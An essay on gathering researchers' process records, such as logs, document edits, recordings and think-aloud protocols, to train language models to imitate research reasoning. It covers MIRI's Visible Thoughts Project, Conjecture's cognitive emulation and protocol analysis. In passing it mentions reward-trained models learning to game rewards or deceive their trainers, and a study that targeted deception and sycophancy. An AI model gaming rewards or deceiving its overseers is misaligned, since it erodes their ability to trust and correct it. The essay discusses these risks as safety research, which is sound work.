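# The data needed to imitate a researcher's reasoning, not only the finished papers

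## What a finished paper leaves out

A process record is any trace of research made while the work is under way, such as speech, notes, logs, edits to a draft or a meeting recording. Some people who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) want to collect these records and train language models on them, hoping the models will then reason about research problems roughly as a human researcher does. They want to fill a gap in the text that models learn from now. Published research consists mostly of results and the arguments for them, with little about the failed attempts, hunches and checks that came before. How much that gap matters depends on how a language model learns.

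### Learning by prediction

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It uses a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training runs the model on real text and compares each prediction with the actual next word. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so it is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats.

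Developers first train a model on an enormous and varied collection of text, a stage called pretraining. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images.

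The training loss is computed only on the words on the page. If a researcher spent a month on an idea that failed and never wrote about it, that work has no effect on the model's weights. A model can sometimes work out an unwritten step, because doing so is the best way to predict the next line. But training doesn't favor the step the researcher took over any other that predicts the next line equally well. Pretraining data does include fragments of the research process, because people do some of their thinking in public on the web, in forums, blogs, and discussions of code.

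Imitation learning means training a model to predict what a person did or said next in a given situation. Pretraining is a loose case of it, in which the situation is the preceding text and the action is the next word. To imitate a researcher more fully, a model would need to be trained on what she knew and had tried at each point in her work and what she tried next, neither of which is in a paper.

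With reinforcement learning, a model needs no human example to copy. The developer rewards outputs that turn out well and penalises those that turn out badly. Developers have combined this with long reasoning traces, the text that a model (or a person) produces on the way to an answer. Human experts don't leave such transcripts, but once a model writes its reasoning down, another model can imitate it. Bengio and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used the reasoning outputs of its R1 model to fine-tune smaller ones.

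The product of research is the paper, the proof or the released code. The process is the order in which people tried things, the ideas they dropped, the hunches they followed and the checks they ran. Models have been trained on a great deal of the product.

### Rewritten order and missing failures

Papers shorten the research process, and the immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar argued that they also misrepresent it. He made the argument in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), which he had given as a BBC radio talk the year before. His complaint was about the standard sequence of introduction, previous work, methods, results and discussion, not about false data. In the results section, he said, the author has to pretend that his mind is an empty vessel into which facts flow, and only in the discussion does he pretend to wonder whether they mean anything.

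Medawar held that experimental work begins with an expectation rather than with observations. The expectation determines which observations count as relevant, which methods the scientist picks and which experiments never happen. In his view, testing a hypothesis is strictly logical, but coming up with one is guesswork and belongs to psychology. If he is right, papers preserve the testing and leave out the guesswork, which makes it hard to learn from them how to come up with hypotheses.

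Medawar gave no data for his claim that scientific papers misrepresent how research happens. He admitted he was exaggerating and offered the claim as a hypothesis for later speakers to test. Tregoning (2026), an infectious disease researcher at Imperial College London, finds him largely right in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*. Tregoning writes that the first figure in a paper often shows the last experiment performed, and that a single story may join separate studies done by different people at different times. This is the testimony of one scientist who writes such papers, not a survey. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, warned that the way teachers use textbooks and research articles could also give undergraduates a false picture of how research happens. A language model learns from the same kind of text, in which a methods section is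 followed by results and hardly ever by a sentence such as "I expected the opposite".

Medawar's remedy was to move the discussion to the front. That would show readers the expectation that survived, but not the ones the researcher dropped or the projects that came to nothing. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the omission of such projects the file drawer problem. By convention, a result in his field counted as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, so even if no effect in a field were real, about one study in twenty would pass the test. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the extreme case in which journals publish only those studies and the other 95% stay in the labs' file drawers.

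He presented this as the worst case, and calculated how many unseen null results a published conclusion could withstand. The evidence for the tendency itself is milder. *Common Misteaks*, a University of Texas page on errors in statistics, quotes a 2009 Cochrane review that found medical trials with positive findings are published more often and faster. An estimate of the number of unpublished studies may be enough for a statistician to correct a conclusion, but teaching a model when to give up on an idea requires the studies themselves.

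Even successful work is published with pieces missing. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose a publishing format that keeps the abandoned branches of a project. They examined 23 machine-learning papers from one 2024 conference, for which experts had listed 8,921 reproduction requirements. The papers fully specified 45.4% of these requirements. The share was lowest for requirements about writing the code, at 37.3%. The same group looked at 24,008 attempts by AI agents at a set of research engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. These runs are poor evidence about how a human researcher spends a year, but they give some idea of how much exploration can precede a success.

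### One experiment, told twice

The following experiment is invented. A researcher has a small neural network that has learnt to judge whether the brackets in a string such as (()()) balance. She wants to know which part of it does the work. The network has sixteen attention heads, components that let it draw on other characters in the string as it processes each one. Her paper gives the matter one sentence:

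> In each of three separately trained networks, performance on the task depended mostly on one attention head. Replacing that head's output with its average value lowered accuracy on unseen strings from 97% to 61% (mean of three networks).

Her log has ten entries.

| | Log entry | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nesting depth is a single number, so I expect a single neuron to track it. Look for one whose activity rises with depth. | A guess and the ground for it, from before there were any data. |
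| 2 | Checked all 2,048 neurons. Best correlation with depth is 0.41. Had hoped for 0.9. | That a sensible idea failed here, and how large a shortfall she treated as failure. |
| 3 | Fitted a simple predictor to a whole layer at once. It recovers depth well, so the information is there but spread out. Doesn't show that the network uses it. | The difference between information that is present and information in use, at the moment when it matters. |
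| 4 | Two days on neurons, enough. New question: what breaks if I take a head away? Set each head's output to zero in turn. Head 3.2: accuracy drops to 52%. | When she quit, and what question she turned to. |
| 5 | 52% is a coin flip. Too good. Later layers may never see a zero there in training, so removing it could wreck them whatever the head does. | To distrust a result that suits her. Probably the most valuable line in the log. |
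| 6 | Used the head's average output instead of zero. 68%. Every other head stays above 93%. | Which check answers the doubt in entry 5. The paper has the method without the reason. |
| 7 | Odd: strings under eight characters don't suffer at all. Memorised? Yes, every one of them is in the training set too. | How she noticed an anomaly nobody had asked about, and traced it. |
| 8 | New test set, no overlap with training. Intact network 97%, without head 3.2 it gets 60%. | Why the paper has the words "unseen strings". |
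| 9 | Trained two more networks from fresh random weights. The key head is 2.1 in one and 3.4 in the other. Can't claim that 3.2 is special. Can claim that there is one such head. | How new evidence narrows a claim. |
| 10 | Should try longer strings. Deadline Friday. Leaving it. | Not much about brackets. Possibly a habit of stopping when the calendar runs out. |

The published sentence includes nothing from entries 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 of the log. For imitation learning, each entry after the first is an action, and all the entries before it are the situation in which she took that action. The ten entries therefore give nine situation-action pairs, while the published sentence gives only one, which goes straight from the question to the answer.

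The log has defects as training data too. Two days may have been too little time to spend on neurons, and a model that learns to predict her next move will learn her mistakes along with her good judgment. The log also doesn't record why she thought of sorting the strings by length in entry 7. She may not know herself, since skilled people rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words.

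### Why imitate a researcher at all

Developers can build a strong problem-solver without logs of researchers' reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. They trace much of the recent progress to methods such as reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer when they are used. Training with verifiable rewards suits tasks like maths and code, where a program can check the answer, but much of research has no such checker. People find out late, if at all, whether a question deserves a year of work, and the choices of good researchers may be the nearest thing to a standard.

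The other motive is safety. In a February 2023 post entitled *Cognitive Emulation*, the London company Conjecture said it wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". If a program plays superb chess by methods no player would recognise, people can't use their experience of human players to predict where it will fail. Conjecture wanted to avoid this by emulating the logic of human thought, without emulating the physical brain. One of its tests was whether emulations could replace some of the people in any system that relies on people without drastically changing how that system behaves.

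Conjecture claimed that people know from long experience roughly what humans can do and how they go wrong, not that humans are reliably good. A system confined to that range would therefore fail in familiar ways, and Conjecture hoped such systems could speed up alignment research. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post replied that people plainly don't know how to build safe institutions out of humans, and pointed to corporations and the AI laboratories' own race. This is a good reply to Conjecture's claim of having much experience with "broadly beneficial and safe" systems, but a weaker reply to its narrower point about familiar failures.

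The post mostly left out how to build an emulation. Conjecture explained that it was withholding technical detail because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which was still on the company's site in August 2026, outlines a method of breaking human reasoning into explicit steps, building a component for each, and using language models sparingly. It describes no test of a finished system. By December 2024, the company had moved cognitive emulation to the last of five phases in its plans, after developer tools and a new programming language, as Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They introduce it as speculation, though they say they have already done a fair amount of work on it. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy is no longer chief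 executive and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI.

Conjecture's approach is quite different from training a model on researchers' logs. A large network fine-tuned on ten thousand logs might write entry 5, the suspicion about the coin-flip result, using computation that had nothing to do with suspicion. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and wanted as little of it as possible. But whoever writes explicit components must first know how the researcher reasons. Leahy and Alfour remark that the techniques mathematicians use to find proofs spread mostly by word of mouth, and say that distilling such intuitions into reusable form would be a major milestone. Both approaches require someone to obtain a record of the reasoning that papers leave out, and to decide how detailed it must be and whose reasoning it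 should capture.

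## Proposals to record alignment researchers at work

The most complete plan for making such a record dates from early 2023. An engineer at Google, writing in a personal capacity, suggested that alignment researchers start saving the intermediate products of their work so that a later model could learn from them how to do research. The engineer knew of no researchers in any field who were recording themselves for this purpose.

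Part of the motive was a concern that once AI can speed up science, the companies that own it may use it to build stronger AI and leave alignment behind. If alignment researchers were the first to stockpile records of their own work, AI could speed up their field without giving others the same help. People who expected powerful AI to take a long time had more reason to like the plan, since the stockpile would have longer to grow.

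The weak point of the proposal is that much of a good log may not be specific to alignment. In the bracket-counting example, the researcher distrusted a result because it was almost exactly what a coin flip would give. Someone trying to make models more powerful needs that habit just as much. The engineer acknowledged that alignment code and ordinary AI code may look much alike, but did not extend the point to documents and conversations. If a model trained on the records learns mostly general research habits, the head start goes to whoever holds the model, whatever they use it for.

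### What to save

Published writing is easy to obtain because other people had already collected it. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) assembled a dataset of about 53.5 million words, mainly from forum posts and preprints, to map the field in *Researching Alignment Research*. They converted each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers that reflects its subject. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five groups, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

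Even finished work proved hard to collect. The first version of the dataset showed the number of alignment preprints falling in recent years. In *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, a summary for forum readers, the group explains that it had started from bibliographies that mostly stopped in 2020. When it trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite and ran it over a large archive of AI preprints, the decline disappeared. The group also named two gaps that no classifier can fill. Some topics have no documents because researchers consider them too dangerous to publish, and questions that are easy to write about are overrepresented. In *AI Alignment Literature*, ccstan99 (2022) described a follow-up project to make the collection searchable for newcomers.

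The alternative is to use only finished work, which the engineer thought offered little insight into how research proceeds step by step. Comments under forum posts are a partial exception because they preserve objections and replies in order, so they could teach a model to judge and revise its own ideas.

The engineer gave code a low priority because OpenAI had already trained Codex, a model that writes programs, on public repositories, and such models would keep improving without help from alignment researchers. The engineer thought the crucial insights were more likely to be in what researchers write to each other. This ranking suits theoretical work better than experimental work. A repository that kept every run and its output would preserve much of what the bracket researcher did in entries 4, 6, 8 and 9 of her log, but few of her reasons.

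Document histories looked more promising. Many alignment researchers draft in Google Docs, which keeps a line-by-line record of edits. A model could learn from this record to predict the writer's next change by minimizing −log p(e | d) over all the edits, where d is the current text and e is the next insertion or deletion. The training data would then include sentences that the writer later removed. The edits don't show why a sentence was removed, but a reviewer's comment next to it sometimes does, and the engineer wanted those comments in the dataset so that a model could practise responding to criticism.

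Researchers could add their old documents. For new ones, the engineer imagined a bot that would log the edit history of any document a researcher shared with it, perhaps character by character. Researchers might also begin each document with their rough thoughts and refine them in place, if this didn't slow them down much. Collecting Slack messages and email wouldn't require researchers to change their habits.

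Much of the remaining work happens in browsers, code editors and other programs that usually aren't logged. Recording the screen and the keyboard would capture it. OpenAI had trained a model called Video PreTraining to play Minecraft from YouTube videos, so learning from a screen was clearly possible. Keystrokes would make it easier, because the model would no longer have to infer from the video which key was pressed. The recording would then pair what was on the screen at each moment with what the researcher did. These actions are very small, however. When the bracket researcher gave up on neurons and turned to attention heads, a keystroke log would show her typing a different command, and a model would have to infer her decision from thousands of such events. The engineer also considered tracking researchers' eyes, but thought the equipment was expensive and the data of little use.

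In meetings, researchers question each other and explain their ideas as fully as they can. Another proposal, which covered only these conversations, called for a tool that would automatically record the audio of calls and make it easy to send selected ones to a shared dataset, on the grounds that papers and posts capture poorly how people work through an idea or find the holes in it. *LLMs for Alignment Research* offers a further reason to value such recordings. It argues that training a model to produce a whole work alone is often easier than training it to collaborate, because the first requires only a collection of whole works. The resulting model can behave like an anxious intern who hurries off to write a report before finding out what the other person wants. Conversations between researchers might supply examples of collaboration.

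The last channel is spoken commentary. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside neural networks, had filmed himself working on a small research problem and explaining his decisions as he went. He trained a toy network without the component that normally encodes each word's position, to see whether it would learn positions anyway. He made the video for human learners, but the engineer expected recordings like it to be even more valuable to an AI. This is the only channel in which researchers are asked to explain their reasons while they work. It also adds the most overhead, which Nanda estimated at 10 to 20% more time, so the engineer advised most researchers to do it only occasionally, if at all.

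The engineer preferred video to audio and audio to text, even though a model would probably train on the text, because researchers can transcribe a video later but can't recover what they discarded.

### Imitation before reward

The engineer wanted this data to train a model by imitation, and chose that method partly for safety. A model trained by reward may learn to earn it by cheating or deceiving the people who give it. The engineer thought an imitator like the original GPT-3 was unlikely to take such strange and exploitative actions, even if it became much more capable. Imitation limits a model to human ability or below. But a developer can run many copies at high speed, so a human-level imitator could still do research far faster than people.

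The engineer admitted that an AI researcher trained by reinforcement learning would probably need much less specialised data at the start, which would make the collection effort less relevant. Experiments on trained models would have to show whether reinforcement learning has in fact removed the need. The engineer's fallback was to train a model as far as possible by imitation, then use human feedback to get it "over the final hump". The less feedback the model received, the more capable it could become before it learnt to game its reward.

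The engineer presented all of this as expectation and offered no experiments to support it. The difficulty that Conjecture's plan was meant to avoid applies here too, since matching a researcher's words doesn't guarantee matching her reasoning. The plan also assumed that a developer could start with something close to a pure imitator, which was reasonable in early 2023. Anyone who fine-tunes a leading model on researchers' logs now will probably start with one that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and it is unclear how much of the safety argument still holds in that case.

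### Who would bother

The most practical reply came from one of the people who had worked on the alignment text dataset. They had discussed collecting process data for about a year without doing anything serious, but were about to work on it full time from February to the end of April. They thought recording had to be "insanely easy" for the people being recorded, or it was "just not going to happen by default", since very few people set it up for themselves. They described this as a job for software engineers who wanted to help with alignment without becoming researchers.

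It also quoted *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, which set a goal of having the interfaces, data pipeline and engineers ready before much stronger models arrived, in the hope that alignment researchers would get disproportionate use out of such tools in the first six months after a release. This narrow goal was a reason to build the recording tools before anyone knew how to use the recordings.

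The engineer had proposed a single organisation that would provide the tools, set standards and perhaps store the data, while participants kept control over its release. Readers could meanwhile start recording their own screens and meetings. People tend to postpone tasks like this, because the inconvenience is immediate and the model it is meant to benefit doesn't exist yet.

### Paying for written thoughts

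Another way to deal with the effort is to pay for it, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, had already tried to do. In November 2021 it launched the Visible Thoughts Project with $1.2 million in prizes and budgets. MIRI hypothesised that training a language model to write out its thoughts would make the model easier to understand, and perhaps more capable. To test this, it needed a large body of human thoughts, written down by the people who had them.

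The thoughts were about the stories MIRI asked for, called "dungeon runs", which take the form of a game in which a player types what a character does and a dungeon master describes what happens. Nate Soares of MIRI said they chose this format because language models were already fairly good at it and an unusually introspective author could probably explain why the next passage should go one way and not another. Soares had little hope for alignment plans that depend on AI systems having thoughts people can read, but he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted evidence on whether modern systems could work that way at all. MIRI first tried to run the project privately in mid-2021, because it might make models more capable, and went public because progress was too slow.

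The unit was a step, one round between the dungeon master and the player. It opened with the dungeon master's thoughts, about 250 words on average, followed by a prompt of about 50 words that the player read. The player replied with an action of perhaps two to twenty words, and the dungeon master restated it as part of the story. The dungeon master could add short thoughts after the prompt or the action, for instance when the player typed something ambiguous.

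In MIRI's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy who has just heard a shout. Before continuing the story, the dungeon master notes that the shout came from Morven, an aggressive first-year student of fire magic, who has found a zombie. The player's roommate Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the next part of the story, Lior hopes aloud that Morven won't set the academy on fire. Someone reading only the story would not know that Lior is mistaken, or that the author planned the mistake.

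MIRI sorted the thoughts into kinds and gave each its own markings:

- *Watsonian* thoughts, after the narrator of the Sherlock Holmes stories, concern the logic of the invented world. Watson would say that he and Holmes met the thief in the alley because the thief was walking back from the pub.
- *Doylist* thoughts, after the stories' author, concern the story as a story. Conan Doyle would say that the characters were stuck and needed a clue.
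- Notes for the long term record facts that later steps must not contradict, such as a character's name or a sprained ankle.
- Optional remarks about the dungeon master's own thinking mark the points where the story has no obvious way forward and the author has to back up.

MIRI planned to train a large existing model, about the size of GPT-3, in two modes. In one, the model would learn to predict the next thought z from the history h of the run so far, with penalty −log p(z | h). In the other, it would learn to predict the next prompt x from the history and the thought, with penalty −log p(x | h, z). The two penalties add up to −log p(z, x | h), the penalty for predicting the thought and the prompt together. Because the two predictions are separate, an operator could read the thought, change it, and see whether the story changed. If the thoughts were good, an untrained observer should also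 be able to use them to predict what would happen next.

A full run would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, and take a skilled author about two months. MIRI guessed that it needed around 100 runs, or 30 million words and about 20 author-years. This single experiment would need more than half as much text as the whole alignment text dataset. The first ten accepted runs would earn $20,000 each, and another $1 million would go to whoever showed they could produce 100 more. At the planned length, that is $20 a step for the first ten runs and $10 a step for the next 100.

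One reader of the announcement worried that predicted thoughts might give no information about how the model arrived at the story, since unrelated mechanisms could produce the two. Another replied that a passage depends on the thought if the thought comes first, whereas a thought added afterwards is a rationalisation. MIRI's format put the thought first, so changing a thought and seeing whether the passage changes is a direct test. However, a paid author could still have come up with the passage first, whatever the order on the page. To check for this, one reader proposed hiding the thoughts in a finished run, asking a second team to invent replacements, and seeing whether judges could tell which set was original. If they couldn't, the genuine thoughts would have no detectable advantage over the invented ones.

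Some people also objected to the format, which required thoughts at every step. A dungeon master plans a great deal in advance, thinks little during many exchanges and thinks hard at a few critical ones, so this requirement might distort the process being recorded. One suggestion was to let authors record themselves thinking aloud and condense the transcript afterwards. A respondent with experience of training models advised starting with a small set of short examples, which would be much cheaper. The benefit of fine-tuning tends to grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a small set should quickly show whether the idea has promise.

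The first partial run to meet MIRI's standard came in January 2022 from a team led by a contributor called Vanilla_cabs. It had 266 steps when MIRI announced it, about a quarter of a run, and earned $5,320. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and offered $10 a step for all new runs. By then it had a graded entry process, as MIRI set out on the project's page: $100 for six to eight sample steps and an outline, $50 for five more steps after feedback, and then a contract. It stopped recruiting writers on 12 October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024. (The project's page gives the year of closure as 2023, which must be a slip, since recruitment was still open then.)

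MIRI (2024) wrote in its newsletter that two of its hopes for the project had failed. It had hoped to build a new type of dataset that would help models show more of their inner workings. It had also hoped the bounty would attract someone able to build an organisation around the project, because MIRI lacked people who could run things without close supervision. By then machine learning had changed, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two years later. The newsletter reported no trained model.

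MIRI did not say what had changed in the field, but one obvious candidate is a result that Google researchers reported in January 2022, two months after the project began. They found that sufficiently large models did better on reasoning problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Models could therefore produce readable thoughts without anyone buying a 30-million-word dataset, although the result did not settle whether those thoughts determine the answer. A corpus of research logs would also take years to collect, and advances in models could likewise make it unnecessary.

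### What fiction can show about research

If MIRI had finished the dataset, it would have shown whether skilled people can write down their reasons at length, how much it costs to have them do so, and whether a model trained on those reasons then depends on them. These findings would have mattered for research records too. The optional remarks about dead ends might have taught a model something about when to abandon a line of thought.

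MIRI's dungeon data could have shown very little about research judgement, because the author decides that there is a zombie and so can't be wrong about it. MIRI required only that the world respond coherently to the player. In the bracket log, nearly every useful entry responds to a result the researcher did not control. The nearest equivalent in the game is the player, who may type something baffling or ignore a question, but MIRI allowed one author to write both parts, which removes most of that surprise.

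### From records to automation

Since 2025, discussion has focused more on automating alignment research than on recording it, and data comes up mainly as an obstacle. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed a shortage of high-quality data among the ways automation could fail. He considered the shortage especially pressing for alignment because the field is so young. His answer was that people must create the data, though he allowed that the barrier might be more fundamental.

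Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which experiments can check, from conceptual research, which neither experiments nor formal proofs can check. This distinction helps show where human records might matter. Some researchers have already automated part of the empirical work without recording anyone's reasoning. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents had scores to improve. The best methods reduced the targeted failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general ability. Kirchner, who led the 2022 text dataset, did this work with Chen and Wen in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

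Conceptual work has no such score. Oesterheld, Cooper and a colleague announced the closest thing to a specialised collection in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*. By November 2025 they were offering it on request to people working on AI safety. They called it half-baked, but very high quality by the standards of AI datasets and the best of its kind available. They also had prompts to share, intended to make models better at criticising conceptual reasoning. The dataset could help a model tell a good argument from a bad one, which is part of research judgement, but it would not show how anybody arrived at the argument.

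Other writers treat the amount of data as one consideration among several. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes between automating processes that people have already designed and automating research itself, including the ideas. Its writer thought many safety tasks of the first kind were within reach and was much more sceptical about the second. The second kind would call for logs, since a team can write down a process it has designed. David Africa lists five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task: how easily people can verify the output, how well they can specify the task, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. Recording researchers would improve only the amount of training data. He advises investing in researchers with good taste and in infrastructure that makes the most of them.

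A direct suggestion to record people came up in discussion of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a report from the research group Forethought on AI applications that could reduce existential risk. One participant expected more from an equivalent of self-play, in which a system generates its own training data, than from collecting data "the hard way". Another largely agreed, but wondered about asking top forecasters to record their working and their meetings for later training. This suggestion concerned forecasting rather than alignment, and the participant who made it worried that better forecasting systems would also have less benign uses.

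University researchers outside alignment have gone further in practice. In *ScholaWrite2.0*, Le describes a University of Minnesota pilot that set out to capture three researchers' whole workflow and the intention behind each activity. Le argues that current AI assistants make shallow suggestions because they can see what a researcher is doing but not why.

As of October 2026, no alignment group, funder or laboratory appears to have published a corpus of alignment researchers' process records. Private ones may be accumulating for a different reason. RobertM's 2026 post *Don’t write for LLMs, just record everything* recommended logging nearly everything done at a computer, including keystrokes, frequent screenshots and transcribed conversations. Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, was building an internal tool to do this. RobertM doubted that getting one's writing into a model's training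 data would achieve much, and intended the recordings as context for a model that someone else had already trained. He described an hour-long technical discussion with Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's head, after which they gave the annotated transcript to a coding assistant and asked it to derive a plan. He reported that this was much faster and more accurate than typing everything up.

The tool removes the objection that ended the 2023 plan, because the person who records gets something back the same afternoon. It also changes what people will want to keep. Someone who needs a plan for a piece of software has no use for a recording of two days spent on a failed idea, and may well delete it.

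## Thinking aloud as a source of data

People who record their own work decide what to keep, and few will keep two days of failure. Psychologists who wanted to see the failures gave people a problem and recorded them saying whatever came to mind as they worked on it. The transcript is called a think-aloud protocol, and protocol analysis is the method of coding it as the steps of a reasoning process.

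Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University relied on thinking aloud because they wanted to write computer programs that solved problems as people do, and a right answer alone was little evidence that a program did so. *Human Problem Solving*, an article based on the last chapter of their 1972 book of the same name, describes their procedure. They would write a program that could solve some kind of problem, collect the most detailed data they could on people solving it, look for differences, and revise the program to bring it closer to what people did. This is roughly imitation learning, except that Newell and Simon revised the program by hand, whereas an algorithm now adjusts a network's weights.

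### From speech to a graph

One puzzle is a sum in which each letter stands for a different digit. At the start, the solver knows only that D is 5.

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

*Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) reprints the instruction given to a participant who was thinking aloud. He had to talk the whole time and say what was on his mind, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet". If he fell silent for more than a moment, the experimenter said "please talk", but nobody asked him to give reasons.

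To code the transcript, an analyst first needs a problem space, which is the set of knowledge states a solver can be in and the operators that lead from one to another. A knowledge state is what the solver knows about the problem at a given moment, and an operator usually adds one small fact to it. If the solver starts in state k₀ and applies operator o₁, the next state is k₁ = o₁(k₀), and the whole session becomes a sequence k₀, o₁, k₁, o₂, k₂ and so on. The analysis of one participant, whom Newell labelled S3, used four operators: work through a column, give a letter a value, list the values a letter could have, and check whether a digit is allowed.

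The first 25 phrases of S3's session come out as follows, counting columns from the right.

| Phrases | What S3 says | Operator | What S3 now knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Goes over the rules | None | D is 5 |
| 5–9 | "each D is 5", so T is zero; writes this down | Work through column 1 (D + D = T) | T is 0, and 1 carries into column 2 |
| 10–13 | Looks for another T, finds none, and fills in the remaining D | None | No change |
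| 14–20 | Notes the A's, the L's and the R's, and that two L's make an R | None | No change |
| 21–22 | Remembers the carried 1, so R must be odd | Work through column 2 (L + L + 1 = R) | R is odd |
| 23–25 | Goes over the reason again | Column 2 once more, starting from the earlier state | R is odd |

The analyst then draws a box for each state and a line for each operator, from left to right. When the solver goes back to an earlier state, as S3 did at phrase 23, the analyst starts a new row underneath. Abandoned reasoning therefore stays in the graph as a dead-end branch. Each line also pairs a situation with an action, like each entry in the bracket log.

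Coding a transcript can correct a speaker's mistakes, but it can also leave out some of his reasoning. S3 said that any two numbers added together make an even number, which is false. He was adding two L's, so he clearly meant a number added to itself, and the coded version records that correct inference. A model trained on the raw transcript would learn from the false sentence. But the graph omits phrases 10 to 20, in which S3 is deciding where to look next.

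Newell accounted for those decisions with an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. One of S3's rules was that when he learnt the value of a letter, he should find a column containing it and work through that column. After T = 0 this rule yielded no column, so a later rule applied, which was to pick a new letter. That letter was R, which led to column 2. An analyst can test this small model of the person by running it and comparing its steps with the graph.

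Waterman and Newell were trying to automate this time-consuming work. Their program, PAS-I, took a transcript that someone had already split into short phrases and produced the graph, using a grammar of the things people say about this one kind of puzzle. It could not handle some of S3's remarks. He said at one point that he had ten letters for ten numbers, and at another that he was two numbers short. Both remarks concern the state of the whole problem, and the program was better at statements about a letter or a column.

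Simon and Newell found that people who solved the puzzle filled in the letters in roughly the same order, starting with T, then E and R. They attributed this order to the structure of the sum. A solver who always picks the column with the fewest unknowns can work out six letters without guessing and has to try alternatives only for the last three. By contrast, trying all 362,880 ways of assigning the digits, at five a minute nonstop, would take about 50 days. They concluded that we learn more about the task than about the solver from a protocol of this kind. This is a reason to doubt that such records are valuable training data for well-defined problems, since a model that practises on the puzzles for reward should find the same route without human examples.

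### Asking for thoughts and asking for reasons

For much of the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists dismissed think-aloud reports as introspection. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that a report is behaviour, like a reaction time or an eye movement. A theory has to explain why the person said it, but need not assume that she is right about her own mind. They expanded the argument into a book, *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993).

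Ericsson and Simon's account rests on short-term memory, which holds the few items a person is attending to. She can speak about those items while they are there. How much speaking interferes with her thinking depends on what she has to do to the items before she can say them, and Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization on this basis.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect |
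|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says something already in the form of words | Multiplying 17 by 45 in her head, she says "315" on the way | None |
| 2 | Puts into words something she holds in another form, such as an image | Sliding numbered tiles around a tray, she says "move 7 up" | Slower, but the same steps |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains before speaking | She gives a reason for each move | The steps themselves may change |

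An instruction to think aloud calls for the first two levels, while the question "why did you do that?" calls for the third, because a person can't explain a move without considering things she might otherwise have ignored.

Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi show the difference. In this puzzle the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith, who made some participants state a reason for every move while they practised on stacks of two to five discs. Those participants needed fewer moves than the others, and did much better when everyone went on to six discs. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who stated their reasons silently improved as much as people who stated them aloud, so the improvement came from having to find a reason.

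The timing of a report also matters. People give concurrent reports while they are working and retrospective reports afterwards. Ericsson and Simon thought people could give a good retrospective report immediately after a short task, when part of it is still in short-term memory. After a long series of similar tasks, the memories interfere with each other. Someone who is then asked "how did you do these?" may fill the gaps with general knowledge about how people ought to do them.

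A question's wording can lead to the same kind of invention. If an experimenter asks "did you use X as a subgoal?", a participant can answer yes without remembering anything. The evidence is stronger if the participant mentions X unprompted. Ericsson and Simon preferred questions about particular events. For example, interviewers once asked pilots back from combat to recall one occasion when they felt disoriented and say what they had seen, heard or felt.

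Even a good concurrent protocol has gaps. With enough practice a step becomes automatic and no longer passes through short-term memory, so there is nothing for the person to report. People also tend to stop talking when a problem becomes very demanding, for example when they are reorganising their whole view of it. A protocol is therefore likely to be thin both where the solver is most fluent and where she is struggling most. (Some psychologists have broader doubts about whether people know the reasons for what they do.)

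### What talking does to performance

Psychologists call it reactivity when asking people to report their thoughts changes how they think or perform. The largest test of Ericsson and Simon's predictions about it is *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011). It pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who did the same task in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was r = −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. This remained true after allowing for differences such as whether the task was mainly visual.

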